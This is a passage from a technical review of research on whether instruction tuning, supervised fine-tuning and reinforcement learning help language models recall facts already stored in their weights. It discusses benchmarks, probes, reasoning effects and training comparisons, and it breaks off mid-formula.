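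Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves encoding but not necessarily recall. In the Gemma family, the facts that a model encoded but couldn't directly recall grew from about 13% of the total at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 27 billion. But the larger model also encoded many more facts, and it could directly recall 47% of them, compared with 6% for the smaller model. Size therefore seems to have helped with both encoding and recall.

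These results show that released models fail to recall many facts they encode, even after all their training. But the results don't compare base models with their tuned versions, so they don't show how many more facts the base models would have missed, or whether tuning caused some of the failures.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model needs to pass only one of two heavily cued tasks to encode a fact, but all four uncued questions to know it. Some gap between encoding and knowing would appear even if every question were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It then encodes

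1 − 0.1² = 99%

of the facts and knows

0.9⁴ = 66%,

a gap of 33 points that has nothing to do with access to memory. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect must be smaller than this, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

The rule for knowing also magnifies differences between groups of facts. If a model passes 96% of individual questions on popular subjects and 88% on obscure ones, then by the same arithmetic it would count as knowing roughly 85% of the popular facts and 60% of the obscure ones, and as encoding over 98% of each. Gemini 3 Pro's results are close to this pattern.

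Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it passed both direct questions on 82.9%, both reversed questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. The direct questions are the fairer comparison because they ask for the same answer as the encoding tasks. On that basis, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it encoded, which is still a lot but roughly half the headline figure.

Calderon and colleagues checked many of their other choices. When they raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly every fact. The three ways they tried of handling partly correct answers gave similar results. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Reversed questions remained harder when the researchers included facts that the models hadn't encoded. They also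 inspected the facts that four strong models all failed in some form, and removed 43 bad ones. But all of these checks still compare passing any task with passing every question.

The encoding tasks could also overestimate how much a model has stored. The text before the missing name is typically about 100 words long, and it may narrow the possible answers even though Calderon and colleagues selected facts they judged hard to guess. Testing the same models on passages about events after their pretraining would show how often context alone is enough. Finally, developers are likely to include Wikipedia in pretraining, often more than once, so a rate of 95% there is weak evidence about facts from other sources.

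### Memorised text that questions cannot reach

Even when a model has memorised a passage, later question-answer training may not enable it to answer questions about that passage. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies. According to *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), when the model learned the biographies first and then trained on questions about half of the people, it couldn't answer questions about the other half. It could answer them when the biographies and questions were mixed throughout training.

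The way documents present facts may explain this. In the Wikipedia article on the film *Oppenheimer*, the sentence that names Jennifer Lame as editor doesn't repeat the title. A model can learn to predict her name from the preceding text without learning to answer the question "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?" If that happens, the weights contain the text but not the fact in a usable form, and there is little for instruction tuning to elicit.

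Jiang and colleagues tested whether this also happens in a model with ordinary pretraining. They trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of which described things its pretraining couldn't have covered, until it predicted almost every word of the articles with near certainty. They then asked it about 256 films from those articles. The question-answer pairs used in training were about other articles, so they didn't contain the tested facts.

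| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions mixed with their own articles, then the test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Training on questions after the articles, the usual order, added only 3 to 5 points. This is one of the cleaner measurements of elicitation by instruction tuning, because the researchers knew what text the model had memorised. Learning the answer format probably accounts for little of the gain, since the articles-only model had also seen 64 question-answer pairs to keep its answers in the right form. Llama 2 benefited slightly, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already learned something about retrieving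 facts from its varied pretraining, which included questions and answers.

Training on questions before the test articles helped far more. With the same test articles, the small model then answered 45% of the questions correctly and the large one 63%. A variation that began with questions alone raised the small model's score to 48.1%. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that has already learned how people ask for facts stores new ones in a form it can use to answer questions.

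These results weaken the inference that a fact encoded in a model can be elicited from it. A model that could recite an article would pass Calderon and colleagues' completion task, but might still be unable to answer a question about the article after ordinary tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama 2 was trained on the same few articles up to ten times, whereas a well-known fact appears in pretraining in many different wordings. Facts that appear in only one or two documents are probably closer to Jiang and colleagues' case.

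### Right answers that a model never gives

A model's internal states can show that it stores a fact even if no amount of questioning would produce it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers given by three tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the knowledge found in their internal states. The study used about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them.

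They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers,

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

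The paper's example asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The table leaves out two of the four wrong candidates. Those two ranked near the bottom on all but one of the scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
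| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities rank three of them correctly, so *K* is 0.375, while the probe ranks all eight correctly and *K* is 1. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

Across the three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. That share fell to 7.2% under stricter conditions that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

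So a model can apparently hold an answer that it practically never gives. This matters for earlier experiments that classified facts by repeated questioning, since some of the "Unknown" facts in the 2024 fine-tuning study may already have been in the weights. But the 9% is only about one in six of the questions that the model never got right. For the rest, the probe found no complete knowledge of the answer, though a better probe might find more.

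The probe can't have memorised the answers, because the researchers trained it on different questions and removed overlaps with the test set. It also doesn't seem to have merely learned which answers the model is likely to give. Its training examples of correct answers were the model's own most likely answers, which would have biased it against answers the model never produced. It is still uncertain whether picking the right answer from a list means that the model stores the fact. The choice may reflect a weaker association, enough to favour Volvo Buses over BMW but not enough for the model to produce the name.

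Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. Instruction tuning would have to raise the probability of the answers missing from the samples from almost zero, and *Inside-Out* doesn't test whether it can. All three models had already been tuned, and the study didn't examine their base versions.

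### What reasoning recovers

A model can sometimes reach a fact by writing something else first. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model reach stored answers. Inferring answers from related facts would also produce some difference, because a model that lacks one fact about a subject often lacks related ones. A few facts near the pass mark would presumably also have passed on a second attempt without reasoning.

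Training a model to reason seems to make its answers more reliable than just telling it to think step by step. Models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently when they used reasoning. The Gemma models, which were only told to think step by step, became more likely to give the right answer at least once but less likely to give it every time.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both EntityQuestions and a cleaned version of SimpleQA, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that required several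 steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so reasoning probably didn't help mainly by breaking questions into parts.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With normal reasoning, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler produced most of the gain. A single copy of the phrase helped less, which shows that the length mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. Too much filler made the results worse.

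The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts the model had written down, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit over repeated attempts, while meaningless text of similar length helped much less. For instance, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without help but correctly when given its own list of the first nine.

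These gains came without any new information, so the right answers must have come from the weights, either by recall or by a better guess. Some of the 100-sample results probably include guesses. One SimpleQA question asks for the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, and a model that tries several recent years will soon reach the correct one, 2018. Lucky guesses are less likely in the EntityQuestions results because the researchers chose relations with many possible answers.

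Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, false facts still went with fewer right answers, but the effect was considerably smaller.

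These results support the elicitation view's claim that the answers are stored in the weights, but they give less support to its claim that tuning elicits them. Tuned models have many answers in their weights that they don't give at once and need extra computation to reach. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models' default reasoning on such questions isn't the best they can do.

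### Probability on the right answer when the model gives a wrong one

A model that answers wrongly may have come close to answering correctly. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how close by adding up the probability that a model gives to every way of starting the right answer. If *S* is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted answer, the total is

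*P*(mass) = sum of *P*(*v* | question) over all tokens *v* in *S*.

In their worked example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names.

| First token | Starts an accepted answer? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | no | 0.312 |
| Saint | yes | 0.244 |
| C | yes | 0.131 |
| St | yes | 0.115 |

Including small amounts on other spellings, the right answer has a total probability of 0.501. But a model that always takes the most probable token starts with "Mos" and gives a wrong answer, because the right answer's probability is split among its different names.

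Yeom and colleagues call a false answer a commitment failure if the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. They tested Qwen and Llama models on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Among tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% of false answers for models with about 1 billion parameters, 41% for Qwen2.5 72B and 47% for Llama 3.1 70B. This fits an earlier finding by Simhi and colleagues that models can state falsehoods with high certainty even when they demonstrably have the right answer.

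The 47% overstates how often a model nearly recalled the fact. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model chose a token that could start the right answer, then continued with something else. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model says Adam Levine, the probability on "Adam" is little evidence that the model was close to answering "Adam Smith". Some of these responses may be correct. The grader searched each response for an accepted answer, so it would count a correct answer in an unlisted form as a hallucination whose first token was right. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a wrong first token despite substantial probability on the right ones, made up 3% to 10% of the tuned models' false answers.

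The paper's comparison of base and tuned models is its most useful part for this question. The third row below shows the clearer cases as a share of each model's false answers, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Qwen2.5 72B, base | Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.3% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Commitment failures, share of false answers | 42% | 41% | 40% | 47% |
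| Those with a wrong first token, share of false answers | 6.0% | 6.0% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Average probability of the wrong first token | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Tuning hardly changed how often the clearer failures occurred, but it did change how strongly the model favoured the wrong token when they did. Yeom and colleagues call this sharpening and attribute it to instruction tuning, because the probability of the wrong token rose with model size in tuned models but stayed near 0.3 in base models. Sharpening can improve accuracy when the right answer is slightly ahead, but it makes errors more confident when a wrong answer is. The small Qwen base models aren't a useful comparison for the failure rates because they usually began their output with a line break instead of an answer.

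The Saint Basil's example is also unrepresentative of large tuned models. Most of the probability these models gave the right answer was usually on a single token, and the wrong token typically had about one and a half times the probability of all the right ones combined. Adding up the probabilities of different names for the right answer would therefore rarely change the model's answer. When Yeom and colleagues chose answers by meaning instead of by token, they corrected only about 2% of the clearer failures in the large tuned models and about 6% in the base models. Most of these errors look more like real uncertainty, with the wrong answer ahead, than like a known answer that lost because its probability was split among several names.

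The paper's findings on longer answers are hard to use because they are inconsistent. The average probability of the right answer just before the model gives a false one is reported as 0.77 in one place and close to zero in another.

Even so, a probability of 0.2 on the right answer is much higher than chance when thousands of names are possible. The short-answer results are good evidence that large models partly store some of the facts they get wrong. The two large base models had about as many such near misses as their tuned versions, so tuning had not turned most of this partial knowledge into correct answers.

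### A measurement that would settle the point

The weights of large models probably hold many of the missing answers in some form. But the evidence doesn't establish that instruction tuning brings them out, because the most thorough studies of storage tested only released models. The missing experiment is to apply a test like WikiProfile to a base model and to the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

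Apart from the usual precautions about answer format, overlapping data and luck, the researchers would need to divide the facts that the base model fails to recall into those that it can complete in their original context and those that it can't. If *r* is the share of questions in a group that the tuned model gets right and *b* is the share that the base model gets right on a second attempt, the estimate of elicitation is

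(*r* − *b*) for encoded facts − (*r* − *b*) for facts not encoded.

Better guessing should help both groups, so the subtraction removes most of its effect. A result near zero would be strong evidence against the elicitation view, and a large positive result would support it. Calderon and colleagues made a similar comparison for reasoning, separating its gains on encoded facts from its gains on other facts.

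The result would be easier to interpret if the main score used only direct questions and applied the same pass rule to encoding and knowing. OLMo 3 would be a good model to test because researchers could compare the published versions from each training stage to separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference training or RL.

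## Whether more examples or reinforcement learning improves recall

If a model stores facts that it fails to recall, different training might improve its recall. Developers could use more examples, choose better ones, or replace supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL). Adding examples has helped little, while the choice of examples makes a moderate difference. RL has produced the largest gains, mostly in models that were already instruction-tuned.

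### The number of examples

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, tuned four base models from the Llama and Qwen families on questions from EntityQuestions. They first measured how well each model had memorised each fact by having it complete 21 differently worded sentences about the fact, such as "Painblanc is located in", ten times each. They then sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions, from "never" to "more than 75%".

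Most models reached their best accuracy, or came close to it, after tuning on 60 examples. Tuning on 960 examples, or on the full training set, did no better and sometimes did worse. Training used each example once, in batches of 16, so 60 examples amount to four weight updates. Four updates can't teach a model many facts, so nearly everything it answered afterwards must have come from pretraining or from guessing. But the experiment doesn't compare the tuned models with base models given worked examples in the prompt, so it can't show that tuning brought out more knowledge than prompting would have.

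The results for each level suggest tuning mostly got the models to state facts they could already complete. The tuned models answered 67% to 96% of questions about the best-memorised facts and at most 8% of questions about facts the base model had never completed. Tuning had more room to improve accuracy on the facts in between. On those that Llama 3 8B had completed at most a quarter of the time, accuracy was 34% after tuning on similarly shaky facts and 16% after tuning on the best-memorised ones. Some of that difference may come from better guessing, because accuracy on the never-completed facts also rose, from 0.2% to 2.3%.

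Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed up with five Llama models in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* and found that accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was often lower at 1,920. Their headline figure, a fall of up to 14%, compares training on 1,920 facts that the model had never completed with training on 240 that it knew moderately well. When both sets contained only never-completed facts, accuracy in Llama 3 8B fell by 8.9 points. The table shows the versions of that model they examined further. Accuracy here is averaged over the five levels, so it isn't the share of all questions answered correctly.

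| How often the base model completed the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, most-changed 20% of weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| More than 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

Extra examples did serious harm only when they contained facts that were new to the model, as expected from the earlier experiments on unknown facts. With familiar facts, eight times as much data changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

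The last column comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues reset the weights that had changed most to their pretraining values. Resetting 20% of the weights reversed more than 90% of the total change and, unsurprisingly, most of the damage. The small changes that remained were enough for the model to keep answering questions. Resetting 60% of the weights reduced accuracy to about 1%, presumably because the model no longer gave answers in the required form. Apparently, only a very small part of this tuning was useful, and enlarging the training set mostly added changes that didn't help.

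These are short trivia answers, and a larger collection of general instructions may teach other things. But Becker and colleagues' comparison with Tülu 3 suggests that such a collection doesn't improve factual accuracy much either.

### Well-known and obscure examples

A model can answer "What is Vanessa Angel's occupation?" by recalling something about her, or by ignoring the name and guessing "actor" because many people in such questions are actors. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue that tuning on obscure facts teaches a model to guess this way, even when it has stored those facts.

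The experiment used PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. The training questions all had the answer USA, soccer or actor, and were split into one half about well-known subjects and one half about obscure ones. All the test questions had other answers, so a model that only repeated its training answers would score zero.

Accuracy was 44.5% after tuning on the well-known half and 37.4% after tuning on the obscure half. The untuned model, given only the question, scored 20.1%. Much of that gap may come from the form of its answers, since the test required an exact match. The 7-point difference between the tuned models is better evidence of a difference in recall, because both had learned the same three answers in the same form.

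Ghosal and colleagues derive the effect in a model with a single attention layer. When the model answers, it divides its attention between the subject (Vanessa Angel) and the type of question (occupation). Training on one fact changes the attention that the model pays to subjects in proportion to

*r*(subject) − *r*(question type),

where each *r* measures how much attending to that part of the question would help the model give the right answer. If the model has stored the fact strongly, the difference is positive and it learns to attend more to the subject. If the fact is weakly stored, the difference is negative and the model learns to rely on the type of question. The update applies to every question of that type, so training on an obscure actor can make the model worse at recalling a painter's occupation, although the painter's occupation is still in the weights.

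This differs from Schulman's argument that the harm comes from facts the model lacks. In a simulation, Ghosal and colleagues included every fact in pretraining and checked that the model could still produce each one in its original form. Tuning on popular facts nevertheless gave accuracy about 10 points higher than tuning on unpopular ones. More pretraining reduced the gap. In real models, obscure facts are also more likely to be missing altogether, so the PopQA result could reflect both problems.

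Training on the more popular half of the questions produced higher scores than training on the less popular half, by about 6 points on the full PopQA benchmark and 4 on the full EntityQuestions benchmark. It also matched or beat training on all the questions. The advantage was greatest on less popular test questions, the opposite of what would happen if models simply did best on questions resembling their training data. Training on a randomly chosen half worked almost as well as training on the popular half, so developers probably don't need to remove every obscure fact from the training data.

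### Reinforcement learning without reasoning

Yang and colleagues made the most careful comparison of SFT with RL for recall. They started from three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model separately on questions from four benchmarks, and told it to answer with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. They removed test questions that shared a fact with the training set, which eliminated 511 of 11,313 questions on TriviaQA and 310 of 3,610 on Natural Questions.

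They compared four kinds of training:

- SFT on the benchmark's reference answers.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model answers each training question five times and then trains on one of its own right answers. Questions with no right answer drop out for that round, and the model samples again after each pass through the data.
- Direct preference optimization, which here teaches the model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer.
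- RL by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question five times, a larger model marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

| Model and benchmark | Before | SFT | Rejection sampling | Preference optimization | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
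| Llama, TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 36.7% | 30.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama, PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| OLMo, TriviaQA | 54.9% | 57.7% | 59.6% | 55.6% | 65.9% |
| OLMo, Natural Questions | 22.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| OLMo, PopQA | 21.1% | 25.7% | 25.9% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
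| OLMo, SimpleQA | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.4% | 51.8% | 53.7% | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 21.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 22.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, PopQA | 17.0% | 22.1% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

SFT added 2.0 points on average across the twelve model-benchmark pairs. It added about 5 or 6 points on PopQA and 2 or 3 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for OLMo and Qwen, but slightly lowered Llama's scores on the latter two. RL added about 10 points on average on the three easier benchmarks and nothing on SimpleQA.

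The advantage of RL over SFT depends heavily on the benchmark. On Natural Questions, RL gained 14 points, while SFT gained little more than 1. On PopQA, RL gained 6.5 points, and SFT achieved most of that gain. PopQA's questions follow a few templates, so SFT can presumably teach a model what sort of answer each template needs.

Because the models had already been instruction-tuned, these results measure what further training adds, not how much the original tuning brought out. They show that after instruction tuning and the later stages, the models still failed to give many answers they could reach, and that more SFT recovered only some of them.

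Some of the measured improvement comes from the grading. To check the grader, Yang and colleagues had people mark 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 11 that they accepted before RL and 5 after. The number of right answers therefore rose by 14 according to the grader, from 45 to 59, but only by 8 according to people, from 56 to 64. The sample is small, but it suggests that RL also taught the models to phrase right answers in a way the grader recognised.

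Another result makes it unlikely that phrasing explains most of the gain. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches with a reference answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by just 1 to 4 points, even though such a reward should teach the expected phrasing very well. It also gives the model no credit for recalling a fact in different words, so it provides fewer rewards to learn from.

The gains carried over when a model was trained on one benchmark and tested on another, except where SimpleQA was involved. They also appeared in larger models, such as Qwen2.5 72B, which went from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. But Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, found little transfer when they used the same method to train Qwen2.5 7B on multi-step questions accompanied by some relevant facts. Accuracy on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA changed by less than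 half a point. Their tests also supplied facts in the prompt, so they don't measure recall alone.

### Sampling the original model 256 times

RL might have taught the models something new, or it might have made them more likely to give answers they already gave occasionally. Yang and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by sampling each model up to 256 times per question and counting the questions for which at least one answer was right.

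Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question in 5% of samples. The chance that at least one of *k* samples is right is

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 5% for one sample, 81% for 32 and practically 100% for 256. If RL raises the model's chance from 5% to 60%, its single answers become much better, but with 256 samples nobody could tell the two versions apart. If the original model could almost never produce the answer and RL taught it, the trained model would still be well ahead at 256 samples.

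On Natural Questions, the models did as well with one or two samples after RL as with 16 or 32 before it, and the gap had narrowed substantially by 256 samples. The same happened on TriviaQA and PopQA. So the original models could already produce most of the answers that they gave regularly after RL. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models helped only slightly, because the right answer was usually less common than some wrong one.

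This is good evidence that RL didn't add many new facts, but weaker evidence that the models had stored the answers, because a model could easily guess right by chance in 256 attempts. A model choosing at random among 100 plausible names would have a 92% chance of picking the right one at least once.

Yang and colleagues took held-out questions that the original model got wrong in its greedy answer and grouped them by how many of 128 samples were right. RL corrected about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 right samples, and 6% to 13% of those with none. An answer that appears in a tenth of the samples is often just a guess, but random guesses wouldn't become right half of the time after training on other facts. Learning which answers are common could still have contributed to the corrections, particularly on questions with no right samples. Questions about events after pretraining would have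 measured this effect, but the study didn't include any.

GRPO probably failed on SimpleQA because the models started at about 4% accuracy. It can learn only from questions where some sampled answers are right, and there were very few such questions. Models of this size may also have stored few of the answers.

### Why hard questions made good training data

Yang and colleagues also grouped the training questions by how often the original model answered them correctly, then trained on equally large sets from each group. Training on questions that the model answered correctly in at least 65 of 128 samples produced 31% of the gain from the full data. Questions with 3 to 64 correct answers produced 70%, and questions with none produced 83%. A mixture of the last two groups matched the full gain.

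It seems odd that a model could learn most from questions it never answers correctly. The explanation lies in how GRPO scores answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share *p* of the answers to a question is right, each right answer gets a score of

√((1 − *p*) / *p*)

and each wrong answer gets −√(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With one right answer in five, the right one scores +2 and the others −0.5. With four right answers in five, each scores only +0.5. If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, every score is zero and the question teaches nothing.

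An easy question therefore soon stops contributing, while a rare success on a hard one has a large effect. The model may still have a small chance of answering a question correctly even if none of 128 samples is right. In training, it sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes through the data, or 40 in all. If each sample had a 0.5% chance of being right, 128 samples would include no right answers about half of the time, and 40 would include at least one about 18% of the time. One success makes the right answer more likely in later samples. The rewards on these questions did start near zero and rise steadily.

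Hard questions made up 18% of the data and produced 83% of the gain. The same amount of moderately difficult data produced 70%, so the advantage of hard questions is smaller than the 83% figure alone suggests.

The result also appears to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that obscure facts make bad training examples. The training methods explain the difference. SFT makes the model reproduce the reference answer to every obscure question, including answers it can't recall, which teaches it to guess. With RL, a question has no effect until the model itself produces the right answer. Correct guesses earn the same reward as recalled facts, but requiring a right answer still filters out most facts the model can't recall.

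### Fresh samples or negative feedback

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways. In RL, the model trains on its own current answers, and it learns from all of them, including the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues think both features are needed. Rejection sampling, which uses only right answers, gained 4.3 points on the three easier benchmarks, compared with 10.1 for RL. It also became unstable on Llama, where accuracy on Natural Questions peaked early and then collapsed.

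Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a smaller experiment. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur near each other in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. They trained on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occurred near each other, and tested on 208 whose subject and answer did so more than 100 times. The tuned version of Qwen3 8B had failed each question in both sets three times. The two sets shared no relations. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while nearly half of the test questions asked about composers.

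Training on the rare facts is very unlikely to have taught the model the frequent ones. Yet RL raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same data raised it to 0.96%. For the larger Qwen3 30B-A3B, RL raised accuracy to 7.05% and SFT to 0.64%. Accuracy started at 0% because the researchers kept only questions that the model had failed.

The reward may have exaggerated the difference between RL and SFT. A response of up to 10,000 tokens counted as right if it contained the answer anywhere, so a model could pass by naming several composers, whereas SFT taught the model to give a single answer. The comparison is still useful for separating the components of RL, as Zhang and colleagues did on the smaller model.

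| Training | Answers it trains on | Learns from wrong answers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | reference answers | no | 1.0% |
| Rejection sampling, static | own, sampled once | no | 2.4% |
| Rejection sampling, iterated | own, resampled for every batch | no | 9.6% |
| GRPO, offline | own, sampled once | yes | 3.4% |
| GRPO, refreshed each epoch | own, resampled every epoch | yes | 7.7% |
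| GRPO, online | own, resampled before every update | yes | 10.1% |

Repeatedly sampling from the current model made a large difference with or without negative feedback. When resampling was constant, negative feedback added only half a percentage point, or one question out of 208. Zhang and colleagues conclude that resampling accounts for most of the gain.

The two studies may be compatible, because they tested different kinds of rejection sampling. Yang and colleagues refreshed the answers only once per pass, by which time the model had changed a good deal. They also kept one right answer per question, which gave easy and hard questions equal weight, whereas GRPO gives more weight to rare successes. Their comparison therefore varies how recent the answers are and how much each question counts, as well as the negative feedback. Zhang and colleagues' comparison has fewer confounds but is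 too small to exclude a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the difference between online GRPO and iterated rejection sampling runs from −3.9 to +4.8 points, and the upper end would be nearly half of the whole gain.

Two GRPO runs on Yang and colleagues' models and data could settle this, with new answers sampled before every update in both. One would be ordinary GRPO, and the other would keep the same scores for right answers but set the scores of wrong answers to zero. If both reached the same accuracy on the 3,300 test questions from Natural Questions, fresh samples would be sufficient without negative feedback. If the run without negative scores stalled or collapsed, negative feedback would be necessary. A second pair of runs that resampled only once per pass through the data would show how much of rejection sampling's disadvantage came from training on answers sampled from an earlier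 version of the model.

The outcome matters for the elicitation view because rejection-sampling fine-tuning is still supervised training on correct answers. If it works as well as RL when the answers are newly sampled, then SFT does poorly because of where its training answers come from and how old they are, and developers could fix that while still using supervised training.

### Rewarding answers that follow reasoning

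Developers usually let a model reason before it answers and reward only the final answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* describes training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this way on TriviaQA. The paper reports two scores, one for exact matches and one for whether the answer extracted from the response contains a reference answer.

| | Before | SFT on the model's own correct reasoning | RL |
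|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 36.5% | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA, extracted answer | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions, extracted answer | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| SimpleQA, extracted answer | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gain on TriviaQA is 27 points by exact match and 10 by the more lenient score, so well over half of the exact-match gain comes from a change in the form of the answers. SFT on correct responses that the model had sampled once helped a little. RL helped more, as in the other studies, though its gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

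RL didn't obviously improve the reasoning. Average reasoning length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and where the trained model was right and the original wrong, the trained model often stated the right answer earlier. This looks more like better recall or guessing than working the answer out.

Prompting can have some of the same effect. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason. Asked directly, V3 answered 43.0% of PopQA questions correctly and R1 answered 51.3%. When a prompt told the models to identify the type of fact and recall related facts before answering, both scored 56.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, but V3's weights evidently stored many answers that it didn't give when asked directly.

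Rewarding reasoning also has a cost. Suppose a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then answers the question correctly. The reward goes to the whole response, including the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such statements. They trained six Qwen and OLMo models with GRPO, on TriviaQA and on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles that the models had studied beforehand. They collected false statements from the reasoning in responses with right answers, then turned each one into a multiple-choice question that had the false statement as an option. For each statement they calculated

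*m* = (average recall after the update that rewarded it) − (recall just before that update),

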